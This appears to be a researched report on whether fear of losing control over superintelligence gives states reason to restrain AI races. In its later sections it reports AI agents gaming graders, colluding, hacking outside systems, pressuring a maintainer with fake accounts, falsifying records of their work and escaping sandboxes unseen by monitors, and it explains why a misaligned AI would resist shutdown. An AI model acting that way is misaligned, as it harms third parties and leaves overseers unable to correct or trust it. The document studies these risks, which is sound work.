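# Loss of control over advanced AI as a reason for international restraint in superintelligence development

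## What is the argument, and where does it come from?

Superintelligence (ASI) is AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Nobody has built it yet. Some researchers and security analysts think that a state that builds it in a hurry could lose control of it, and that the damage could spread beyond its borders. They think this gives every other government a reason to slow or stop the race, either by threatening the project or by agreeing that all will hold back.

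The argument took this form in March 2025 in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper by Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. The paper is built around a dilemma, which the Center for AI Safety restated for a general audience in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*. A state that builds superintelligence could undermine the security of all states if it loses control of it, and the security of its rivals if it keeps control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore expected rivals to threaten or carry out preventive sabotage to disable the project before it succeeds or fails dangerously. They called the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).

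A state that keeps control of a superintelligence endangers its rivals and may gain enormously, but a state that loses control endangers itself as well. The argument for restraint from loss of control rests only on the second branch, because only that branch gives the racing state a motive to stop that does not depend on what its rivals might do to it. Fear of domination is a separate motive, and it can push a government to join a race as easily as to oppose one.

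### The terms

Superintelligence would be more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that does most cognitive tasks about as well as capable people. Neither is likely to arrive on a single identifiable day, because AI ability is uneven across tasks. Hendrycks made this point in a Lawfare podcast, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025), saying that a system might do most of the work on mathematics papers before any robot could fold laundry. A government watching a rival would see capabilities arrive one at a time and would have to judge for itself when together they had become dangerous.

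Loss of control means that people can no longer meaningfully constrain or correct what an AI system does. By this definition, even a serious failure is not a loss of control if the operators can still switch the system off.

One way humans could lose control is through intelligence recursion, fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors. Hendrycks asked listeners to picture a company with about 200 researchers that then acquires 100,000 world-class AI researchers, working around the clock at 100 times human speed. People would have little time to check what each generation of systems had built into the next.

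A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals, including nuclear powers. The idea comes from philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In *Superintelligence 7*, an online reading group discussion of the relevant chapter led by Katja Grace (2014), one participant took the book to mean "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". The participant suggested that the United States may have met this high standard in 1945, when it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had just survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that losing a few cities would hardly have defeated it.

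In a race, each side puts speed ahead of safety because it fears the other will develop superintelligence first. Fast development and commercial rivalry count as a race only if both that fear and the sacrifice of safety are present. Restraint means any slowing, limiting or halting of superintelligence development, whether a state chooses it, agrees to it or is forced into it.

### Five premises and a conclusion

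With these terms in place, the argument has the following steps:

1. A state racing to superintelligence may well lose control of it.
2. The harm would reach other states.
3. Racing raises the chance of losing control.
4. Other states can detect the danger and do something about it.
5. Acting costs them less than the risk it removes.

Therefore other states have reason to restrain the racing state and, by symmetry, to restrain themselves.

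The reason is one of self-interest. A government could be wholly indifferent to the welfare of foreigners and still have it.

Premise 2 separates this argument from ordinary military rivalry. A state may be pleased when a rival's missile blows up on the launch pad, but Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that "No state has an interest in its rivals losing control of ASI." If that is wrong, and the damage would stay within one country, its rivals' best course may be to do nothing.

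Premise 3 is needed only for the case against racing. If superintelligence were just as likely to escape from a slow and careful project as from a hurried one, states would still have a reason to oppose building it at all, but no reason to single out racing. An agreement that merely slowed everyone down would not reduce the risk.

A little arithmetic shows how the premises fit together. Let *p* be the probability that the racing state loses control if nobody interferes, and *q* the probability if another state does interfere. Let *H* be the harm that the other state would suffer, and *C* everything that interfering would cost it, including the benefits of AI it would forgo and the chance of provoking a war. The other state has reason to act when

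(*p* − *q*) × *H* > *C*.

Premise 1 makes *p* large enough to matter, and premise 2 makes *H* large for a bystander. Premises 3 and 4 create a gap between *p* and *q*, since interference is useless if a slower project is no safer or if nobody can detect or affect the project. Premise 5 is the inequality.

Premise 5 can be false even if *H* includes human extinction, because some ways of interfering carry catastrophic risks of their own. Suppose a government puts the racer's chance of losing control at 10 percent and thinks that sabotage would lower it to 7 percent, but also sees a 4 percent chance that sabotage would start a nuclear war, which it regards as equally bad. Sabotage would then add more risk than it removes, so the government should leave the racer alone or find a less dangerous way to reduce the risk. Whether premise 5 is true therefore depends on the form of restraint. It may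 be false for bombing a data center and true for a treaty, or the reverse if the treaty would restrain only the states that comply with it.

A government can easily resist the last step, from restraining a rival to restraining itself. It can accept all five premises about its competitor but reject the first one about itself, arguing that its own engineers are more careful. That may be true, but the competitor will act on its own estimate of the danger and has no reason to take the government's word. The government should therefore expect rivals to treat its project like any other.

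### How the idea developed

The fear of runaway machines is much older than the argument for restraint between states. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than any person at all such activities could design better machines still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo observed that discussions of AI rarely leave out this passage, but many quotations drop the condition about docility, which contains the whole problem of control. The case for hurrying also goes back to this paper, whose abstract begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine."

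Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) is mainly about whether humans could keep a superintelligence under control. Its central comparison is with gorillas, whose fate now depends more on humans than on gorillas themselves. The fate of humans would likewise depend on a superintelligence, though humans have the advantage of acting first. Bostrom also considered how a race could undermine that advantage, since a team that spends effort on precautions may fall behind one that does not, and he discussed international collaboration as a remedy.

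The clearest early statement of the claim that other states' accidents are a matter of national security is *Technology Roulette* (2018), which Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Danzig accepted the US military's reasons for seeking technological superiority but denied that superiority amounts to security. Complex and opaque technologies produce accidents, and deterrence "is a strategy for reducing attacks, not accidents". Rivals copy new technologies soon after they appear, and Danzig expected many rivals to have safety standards "less ambitious and less well funded than ours". Pathogens, AI systems or computer viruses that other countries release by mistake "could become as much our problem as theirs". The United States would therefore have to help its opponents keep control of what they build, through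 agreed reporting systems, shared controls, common contingency plans and treaties.

Danzig thus stated premise 2 and much of the conclusion seven years before MAIM. But Danzig used "loss of control" broadly, to cover accidents, unforeseen interactions and sabotage in many technologies, and expected the American security establishment to suffer it on a number of occasions. Most such losses would be local and recoverable, so Danzig's historical cases give only limited support to a premise about an AI that nobody can correct. Danzig also wrote that threats cannot deter accidents. MAIM depends on the possibility that a threat could still deter a government from starting an accident-prone project.

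In 2024 the opposite policy gained ground in Washington. In June Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recommended that the United States compete fiercely to stay ahead, partly for safety reasons. He argued that a country with a healthy lead could use some of it to do extra work on keeping its AI under control, and could then negotiate a safety regime from a position of strength. In November the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024) opened with a recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI and acquire it. The commission, which advises Congress, defined AGI as AI that matches or exceeds humans in all cognitive domains and "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task", which most people would call superintelligence. It asked for multiyear contracting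 authority for AI, cloud and data center companies and a defense priority rating that would give the project's suppliers precedence over others, but attached no safety condition. Cleveland (2024), in *Opening Statement of Robin Cleveland, Chairman*, announced that the commissioners had approved the report unanimously and took this as a sign of bipartisan consensus on China policy.

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman responded that winter in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argued that a government that wants to race must assume both that the first state to build superintelligence gains a decisive military advantage and that states are rational and know this. But a rival that shares those assumptions has a strong reason to attack before it loses, so the beliefs that motivate the race also make it extremely dangerous. Hendrycks gave Frazier and colleagues a more practical reason for dropping the Manhattan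 Project plan: China had drawn much closer, and nobody could assume that either country would have a substantial lead. If he is right, Aschenbrenner's safety margin may never exist.

*Superintelligence Strategy* followed in March 2025, and replies came within weeks. Most criticized the sabotage proposal (premises 4 and 5). Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argued against it in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asked what would have to change for the proposal to meet the conditions for deterrence, and Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash examined the risks of preventive attack for the research organization RAND. Others doubted the peaceful route. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) judged traditional arms control ill-suited to AGI and looked to new arrangements,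 including an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. Its contributors also debated whether the greater danger lies in the race itself or in the ambiguous period before AGI arrives. Little of this criticism disputed the premise that a runaway AI would harm everyone.

In October 2026 Rendall and colleagues presented the argument to scholars of international relations, who had written a good deal about AI and war but had concentrated on systems built for particular tasks. Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers in an AI race. A state could lose the race, or the race could set off a war, and both dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. The third danger, that people lose control of the AI altogether, is new to the field, and they explain it in the field's own terms. International relations scholars call the world of states anarchic because no authority stands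 above the states. A state with a decisive advantage could replace that anarchy with a hierarchy, and if a superintelligence escaped human control, "it might itself become the hierarch". Rendall and colleagues also note that the usual reason for expecting advanced AI to seek power, that power helps with almost any goal, resembles the neorealist explanation of why states seek it.

Their remedy is milder than Hendrycks's. They want the United States to avoid provoking a race and to share what it learns about keeping AI under control, including with China. They cite a precedent from the Cold War, when the United States gave the Soviet Union information about permissive action links, devices that hinder unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon.

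### Should, will, already do

Writers on this subject often conflate the claims that states should restrain one another, that they will, and that they already do. The five premises support only the first claim. A government can have a strong reason to act and still not do so. Governments might also restrain one another without accepting any of the premises, only because each fears being dominated.

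The claim that states *will* act also requires leaders to believe the premises in time and win their own countries' support. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that as AI agents improve, more decision-makers will join what Schmidt calls the San Francisco school, which holds that very powerful AI may be only years away, and will then refuse to let a rival start an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues firmly believe that states should act but are less confident that they will. They argue that policymakers who have no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. But they allow that if one side's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, the other might risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban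 missile crisis.

The claim that states *already* restrain one another is the boldest of the three and has the least support. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote that MAIM already describes the AI superpowers' position. Later the same month, Hendrycks told the podcast that he was describing "where the world might be at later", and that he did not think China was aware of the idea. The two statements are compatible if the paper meant only that each side could already disable the other's data centers, but deterrence also requires each government to know about the threat. A reader of the Center for AI Safety newsletter passed on a related objection from the journalist Robert Wright, that if the theory were right and current projections sound, a rational adversary would be sabotaging American AI projects by now. The lack of visible sabotage is weak evidence against the theory, since saboteurs hide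 their work and a rival might prefer to let the Americans finish and steal the result. Still, governments do not appear to have accepted the argument and begun to act on it.

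## How could a state lose control of its AI, and how likely is that?

The first two premises of the argument are that a state racing to build superintelligence may well lose control of it, and that the harm would reach other countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes three ways people could lose control. A society could become too dependent on AI to overrule it, one person could deliberately release a dangerous system, or automated research could outpace its safeguards.

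### Three routes

A state could lose control of its AI by gradually coming to depend on it, even if the machines never rebel. Companies that let AI make decisions outpace companies that wait for people to decide, so the slower companies do the same. At first the systems write emails and handle paperwork. Later they run departments and supply chains that no person could manage, and people lose the skills they would need to take over again. Armies come under the same pressure to adopt AI, since a force without it would lose to a force that has it. In the end people may still be able to switch the systems off, but doing so would cut off their own livelihoods, much as shutting down the power grid would today.

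This would be a real loss of control, but it gives other states little to act on. It would not happen at a particular moment or result from a single project, so a rival would not know what to sabotage and negotiators would not know what to prohibit. The rival is probably heading toward the same loss of control.

One person with access to a capable AI that lacks safeguards could deliberately release it. An early example was ChaosGPT, an AI agent with instructions to cause harm, which achieved nothing. Hendrycks and colleagues think a much more capable agent could copy itself to data centers in many places, steal money online as North Korea has done, blackmail its opponents and, in the worst case, attack humanity with biological weapons. The main defense is to keep such systems away from people who would release them. A terrorist's AI would threaten both the United States and China, so both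 have a reason to want this, and it doesn't require them to slow their own research.

An intelligence recursion matters most for restraint between states. It would happen inside a particular project at a particular time, and someone in authority would have to decide to start it or allow it.

### A decade of progress in a year

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a company running 10,000 copies of an AI researcher at 100 times human pace, a smaller version of the example Hendrycks gave on the podcast. The copies would do as much work in a year as a million human researchers. Many would duplicate one another's work or wait for experiments to finish, so progress would not become a million times faster. But even a tenfold speedup overall would fit a decade of AI development into one year.

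Tenfold is modest next to the size of the workforce. If the company already had 1,000 human researchers, the copies would increase its research labor about a thousandfold, and progress would still become ten times faster if it grew only with the cube root of labor. The example nevertheless assumes a good deal:

1. The AI can do all of the research by itself.
2. The company has enough chips to run the copies and their experiments as well.
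3. Very little of the work is stuck at its old speed. If AI made everything else 100 times faster but 9 percent of the work took as long as before, the overall speedup would be about tenfold. If 20 percent took as long as before, it would be less than fivefold.
4. Each advance leads to another, without leveling off.
5. Safeguards do not improve as fast as the systems.

The first assumption probably does not hold yet. In September 2026 the non-profit evaluator METR examined Claude Mythos 5.2, the newest and most capable model from the American company Anthropic. METR (2026) was uncertain but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. But according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, METR estimated that AI was already making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and perhaps as much as 3 times. At 1.9 times the old pace, a decade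 of progress would take a little over five years.

Anthropic's own account is slightly more cautious. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September, describes the model as far from substituting for the company's researchers and reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. All these figures are for people working with AI tools, so they are a poor guide to how fast research would go once it no longer needed people. It could go much faster, or not much faster if experiments are the bottleneck.

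The fifth assumption links fast progress to a loss of control. Hendrycks and colleagues write that if people start a "full-throttle" recursion, even with the best existing safeguards, "losing control is highly likely and the default". They give two main reasons. The developer would have to control the first generation of systems, and today's safeguards are not reliable enough for that. The developer also could not safely test the later stages in advance, because a realistic test might itself cause a disaster. Errors could also accumulate. If each generation had a 95 percent chance of building a successor that kept to the developer's intentions, and nobody corrected the failures, the chance of getting through ten generations without a failure would be about 60 percent.

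No experiment has tested this claim. The million-strong workforce could also work on safety, and the developer could stop between generations to check what had changed. But the safety work would be useful only if the first generation were trustworthy, and a developer in a race may think it has no time to stop.

### Why would an AI resist correction?

Developers shape an AI's goals through training rather than writing them in line by line. In reinforcement learning, one of the main training methods, the system attempts a task many times, a person or a program scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behavior more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, so a system can score well without doing what they want. A system scored on whether its software passes tests may learn to write good software or to tamper with the tests. Rendall and colleagues compare a badly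 specified goal to the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, whose enchanted broom keeps fetching water while the house floods.

A perfect score in training doesn't show that an AI has the goals its developers intended. The grader sees what the system does but not why, and many different goals can produce the same behavior. Researchers call an AI misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. An AI that can tell a test from real use could behave well only in the test, and current systems can often tell the difference.

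A misaligned system would have a reason to resist correction almost regardless of its goal, because it will not achieve that goal if somebody switches it off or retrains it to pursue a different one. A sufficiently capable system that plans ahead would therefore try to prevent both. It would not have to be conscious or hate anyone. Stephen Hawking, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, compared such a system to an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam.

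Rendall and colleagues say it is a fallacy that people could simply switch off a superintelligence, as many assume, because the system could spread copies of itself, break into critical systems to gain bargaining power, or persuade its operators to leave it on. They think the only chance to stop it would come before it reached superintelligence. They also describe a standoff in which people fear that AI will gain the upper hand and AI anticipates that people may shut it down, so each has a reason to strike first even if both would rather cooperate.

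The reasoning has gaps. A system with a reason to resist would do so only if it pursued its goals fairly consistently over long periods, though developers are trying to build such systems because they are useful for long tasks. A superintelligence's goals also might not conflict with human ones. Some writers have suggested it might adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall and colleagues answer that philosophers dispute whether intelligence leads to moral insight, and that a system could have the insight and ignore it.

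### When does the harm cross borders?

Other states have very different reasons to care about an AI failure depending on whether operators contain it, it does costly damage abroad, or it permanently ends human control.

If an AI breaks its rules inside one company's network, and the staff stop it and repair the damage, foreign governments may want to hear about it, but they suffer almost no harm. In the earlier formula, *H* is close to zero.

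A costly international incident would damage systems or injure people in several countries before anyone stopped it. Computer worms, which have no intelligence, have already done such damage. Governments would have good reason to ask for prompt warnings and common security standards, but not to take large risks themselves. Suppose a foreign project has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of damage to a country. Removing that risk is worth about $500 million to the country, which is enough to justify paying for inspectors and a hotline but hardly enough to justify a confrontation with a nuclear power.

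In a permanent loss of control, people could not stop the system anywhere or undo what it had done. *H* could then include human extinction, and even a small probability might justify great expense. The argument for sabotage or a moratorium depends on the risk of this outcome, but the risk of a costly incident is enough to support accident reporting.

A permanent loss of control would be unlikely to stay within one country. A system trying to avoid shutdown would be safer with copies in several countries, so that no single government could reach them all. It could also look abroad for money and computing power, and borders would not stop a pathogen it released. Some governments might take it in. Rendall and colleagues quote the researcher Lukas Gloor's suggestion that an AI could send its source code and engineering instructions to foreign governments, "with the promise of helping them attain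 world domination".

Rendall and colleagues also say that a superintelligence could spread through the internet like a computer virus, but escape would be harder than that for anything like present systems. A virus is a small file that runs on an ordinary laptop, whereas a leading AI model needs many specialized chips, whose owner may notice the unauthorized use. This may become less of an obstacle, since Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms eventually to make superintelligence possible on widely available hardware. Even an AI that never left its country would threaten neighboring states if it controlled the army. Premise 2 is therefore hard to dispute if a state permanently loses control of its AI, but it is more doubtful whether that will happen.

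### What AI systems did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, broke into Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had been testing how well tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone, could exploit software flaws. Two researchers from METR and one from the safety organization Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to communicate and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and that about 700 of these agents had joined the attack (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

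The trouble usually began with agents that had mistakenly been given impossible tasks. They could pass only by fooling the automatic grader, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked, rather than to steal the answers. Agents recognized that the attack went beyond their task and joined it anyway. Some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others, and one became a coordinator that handed out about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. About 7 percent of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated contained small-scale false records of what the agent had done.

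The investigation had limits. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, but they accepted free computing credits, and OpenAI could remove confidential material from their report. The transcripts, about 1,300 of them, were too long to read in full, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. They did not examine a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

This incident was a large-scale case of agents pursuing a score in ways their developers did not intend. It was not a loss of control as defined here, because there is no sign that the agents could have kept running against OpenAI's will, and their activity declined after many of the runs ended. But they had been organizing for more than two days before the attack began, and being able to shut agents down is of little use to people who do not know they need to. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*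 (2026) reported that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments, and that researchers did not expect better security alone to prevent similar incidents.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had a comparable experience when it gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The model had internet access and lacked the public version's safeguards. In 9 of 43 runs, it took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). AISI (2026) reported that in the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

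*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the exercise to test whether the model attacked because it thought the people were part of the simulation. The model did often reason that its targets were simulated, but on invalid grounds. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said an attack would harm real people when the researchers asked it directly. They found similar results in models from other companies, so the problem is not limited to Anthropic.

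Few severe cases have been found. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems. In each, the model had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe, though an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four incidents. The incidents made Anthropic less sure of its safety case, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 raised the company's rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

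### Watching the systems

People can correct an AI only if they notice that something is wrong. Developers commonly use a second AI to monitor an agent by reading its actions, its written reasoning or both. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported on 2 December that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI's summary for general readers, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), explains that this is a concern because "Alignment is not solved".

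*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes an experiment in which AISI had models try to escape from simulated sandboxes, closed environments that limit what a program can reach. A monitor watched the models' actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without raising an alarm in 45 percent of its attempts, against less than 15 percent for earlier models. AISI was testing a pre-release version with its safeguards off, but the model still refused to try in 64 percent of its runs, which are not counted in the 45 percent. If it refused equally often in every sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16 percent of all its runs in the weakest one. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complex actions.

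AISI also measured how much a model can work out without writing anything down. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from about 6 minutes for earlier models. A monitor that reads written reasoning cannot catch a plan the model never writes down. According to 凤凰网, AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that these trends will reverse on their own.

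Anthropic nevertheless rated the risk from misalignment in Mythos 5.2 as low, and Mowshowitz tentatively agreed. Ritika Verma of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, worries about the field as a whole, and argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (2026) that laboratories moved quickly to contain their agents after the summer's incidents, but that their ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do.

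### From present systems to superintelligence

In 2026, unintended goals, knowing rule-breaking and cooperation between agents all appeared in commercial systems without anyone asking for them, so they can no longer be dismissed as only predictions. But the argument for restraint also depends on the possibility of systems that people cannot stop, and nobody has observed one. Most of the 2026 incidents also occurred under unusual conditions, in hacking exercises with the safeguards off, often with impossible tasks or accidental connections to the internet.

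Good test results are also hard to interpret. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. The LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that in 43 percent of Anthropic's audit transcripts for the model, a judge found that awareness of being tested had shaped an actual choice, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic published little about how that awareness changes the model's behavior. Mythos 5.2's frequent refusals in AISI's sandbox experiment could therefore reflect good conduct, greater care under observation, or both.

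In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic acknowledges that models may have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, that they may recognize tests more often than it believes, and that their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. If such a change came, a good record with weaker models would be a poor guide to how stronger ones behave. People can correct AI systems today partly because they still have more power than those systems. Rendall and colleagues add that apparent success could make people complacent, as they think the absence of nuclear war has made people complacent about deterrence.

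### Estimates of the risk

In the largest survey of researchers, Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 AI experts in 2023, before any of these systems existed. Rendall and colleagues report some of the answers. The experts gave even odds that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047, though many would now choose an earlier date. Forty percent thought there was at least a 50% chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. More than half thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten times faster in the five years after AI outperformed people at most tasks. None of these is an estimate of the chance of losing control, since a power-seeking AI might fail to gain power.

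Anthropic rated the risk from its own current models as "low", while Hendrycks and colleagues judged loss of control "highly likely" supposing that somebody had already started a full recursion. Because they assess different situations, the two estimates conflict less than they seem to. The argument between states depends on a third probability, that a particular state loses control if it races and nobody interferes.

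A government could estimate that number by multiplying three probabilities: that the state reaches superintelligence, that the system then has goals that conflict with human ones, and that people fail to correct it in time. If each is 50 percent, the result is 12.5 percent. A skeptic who puts each at 10 percent gets 0.1 percent. Nobody has data that would settle which estimate is closer to the truth.

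Before the first atomic test, some Manhattan Project scientists feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk at three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the real risk lower. Even the skeptic's figure of 0.1 percent is more than 300 times Compton's limit. The comparison is limited because the physicists could calculate their risk from known laws, and nobody can do that for superintelligence.

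### The skeptics

Political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can "constructively define" a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people cannot currently conceive of. Rendall and colleagues take him to be discounting the threat for this reason, and reply that a danger can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They note that viruses were hard to conceive of before modern medicine, yet biological warfare has turned out to be a real risk. Their reply is sound, but Fearon's question is still a reason to doubt precise estimates. If nobody can describe what a superintelligence would do, an estimate of 12.5 percent cannot be defended over one of 0.1 percent with much confidence.

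Skeptics including Fearon also doubt that AI could change the world so quickly, because even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before anyone can use them. Such delays would slow economic growth, and probably an AI that needed factories, but they would do less to slow an AI that worked through computers and persuasion.

The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the very idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2025), which Rendall and colleagues count among the strongest skeptical pieces. He argues that an explosion requires very rapid growth to continue for a long time, while research normally gets harder as the easy discoveries run out. He adds that the slowest part of the process holds back improvement, and that improvement eventually meets physical limits.

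These objections count against the third and fourth assumptions in the worked example. One reply is that a tenfold speedup from a thousandfold increase in labor already allows for steeply diminishing returns. Another is that people could lose control without an explosion, through gradual dependence or to a system only somewhat more capable than they are. But if Thorstad is right, people would have more time to notice and correct failures. That would lower the probability of permanent loss and weaken Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that loss of control is the default.

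Rose Hadshar reviewed the evidence on power-seeking AI in 2023 and concluded that it was hard to be extremely confident either that it "poses a large existential risk, or that it poses no existential risk". Since then, the evidence of misaligned behavior has become much stronger, but there is still no evidence that a system could defeat determined human efforts to stop it. Her conclusion therefore still holds, though there is somewhat more reason to worry. Rendall and colleagues argue that, given the stakes, it would be foolish to ignore the danger even for someone who thinks it is probably unfounded. That is a good reason to take measures with few drawbacks, but before taking measures that could themselves start a war, a government would need a better estimate of the probability of losing control than anyone can now give.

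## Does racing make a loss of control more likely?

Premise 3 requires only that racing make a loss of control more likely, however likely it already is. Racing must raise the risk to some extent, because a race by definition puts speed ahead of safety, and dropping precautions raises the risk unless the precautions were useless. But we can't infer from the definition how much safety rivals would give up, or whether a state that refused to race would be any safer.

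### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this choice. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

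A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival succeeds, where *e* stands for enmity. A team with zero enmity does not mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

The maximum capability, µ, determines how much skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds one point to a team's score. If capabilities range up to 10, that is rarely enough to change the winner, but if they range only up to 0.5, the weakest team can beat the strongest by dropping enough precautions.

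Armstrong and colleagues looked for the equilibrium, the set of choices in which no team would gain by changing only its own choice, under each of three assumptions about what the *n* teams know.

1. **Nobody knows any team's capability, including their own.** A small cut in safety raises a team's chance of winning by the size of the cut divided by µ, and winning rather than losing is worth *e* × *s*. The cut also adds a risk of disaster, but only if the team wins, which happens one time in *n*. The gain and the loss balance at *s* = µ/(*en*).
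2. **Each team knows only its own capability.** The equilibrium is *s* = *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1). Strong teams are careful because they expect to win anyway, and weak teams gamble.
3. **Every team knows every capability.** Only the gap Δ between the top two matters. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the runner-up can overtake it only by going below *s* − Δ. The runner-up would gain nothing by this if *s* is at most Δ/*e*, so the leader chooses *s* = Δ/*e*.

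In each case, a result above 1 means complete safety.

Suppose there are two teams, with an enmity of 1 and capabilities that range up to 2. The formulas then simplify. Teams that know neither team's capability choose complete safety, teams that know only their own choose a safety level of half that capability, and a leader that knows both chooses a safety level equal to its lead. The table gives the chance of disaster when team A, with a capability of 1.6, faces a close rival and a distant one, and the average chance over all possible pairs of teams.

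| What the teams know | Rival at 1.2 | Rival at 0.4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 20% | 20% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 60% | 0% | 42% |

A wins in all three cases below. If it knows only its own strength, it chooses a safety level of 0.8 and accepts a 20 percent risk. If it learns that its rival is only 0.4 behind, it has to cut its safety level to 0.4 to stay in front. If it learns that the rival is 1.2 behind, it can take every precaution and still win.

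Information about rivals therefore makes distant races safer and close races more dangerous. On average the harm is greater here, and it grows in relative terms as skill becomes more important. When teams know only their own capability, the risk is high only if every team is weak, but when they know everyone's, it can also be high if two strong teams are close in capability. If capabilities range up to 10, the average risk is about 1 percent when teams know only their own capability and 10 percent when they know everyone's. The result can reverse when both skill and enmity matter less. With both µ and *e* at 0.5, the risk is 78 percent if teams know only their own capability and 67 percent if they know everyone's.

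Reducing enmity lowers the risk in every version of the model. In the two-team example, halving enmity cuts the average risk from 33 to 19 percent when teams know only their own capability, and from 42 to 23 percent when they know both. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend merging teams, since adding competitors usually increases the danger. They are more cautious about secrecy, which might discourage corner-cutting but would make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

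In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team without rivals would choose complete safety, so competition causes every disaster. Much of this apparently strong support for premise 3 comes from the model's assumptions that precautions slow a team down and that any team willing to go slowly enough can be completely safe. Nobody knows whether the second assumption holds for superintelligence. If it doesn't, a slow project would also carry some risk, and racing would add an unknown amount to it.

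### When luck matters

In this model the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Real research depends partly on luck, so Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, gave the team that is behind some chance of winning. That chance falls as what they call decisiveness rises. At a decisiveness of 1, a team with a lead of 0.4 points wins about 60 percent of the time, and at 10 it wins about 98 percent of the time.

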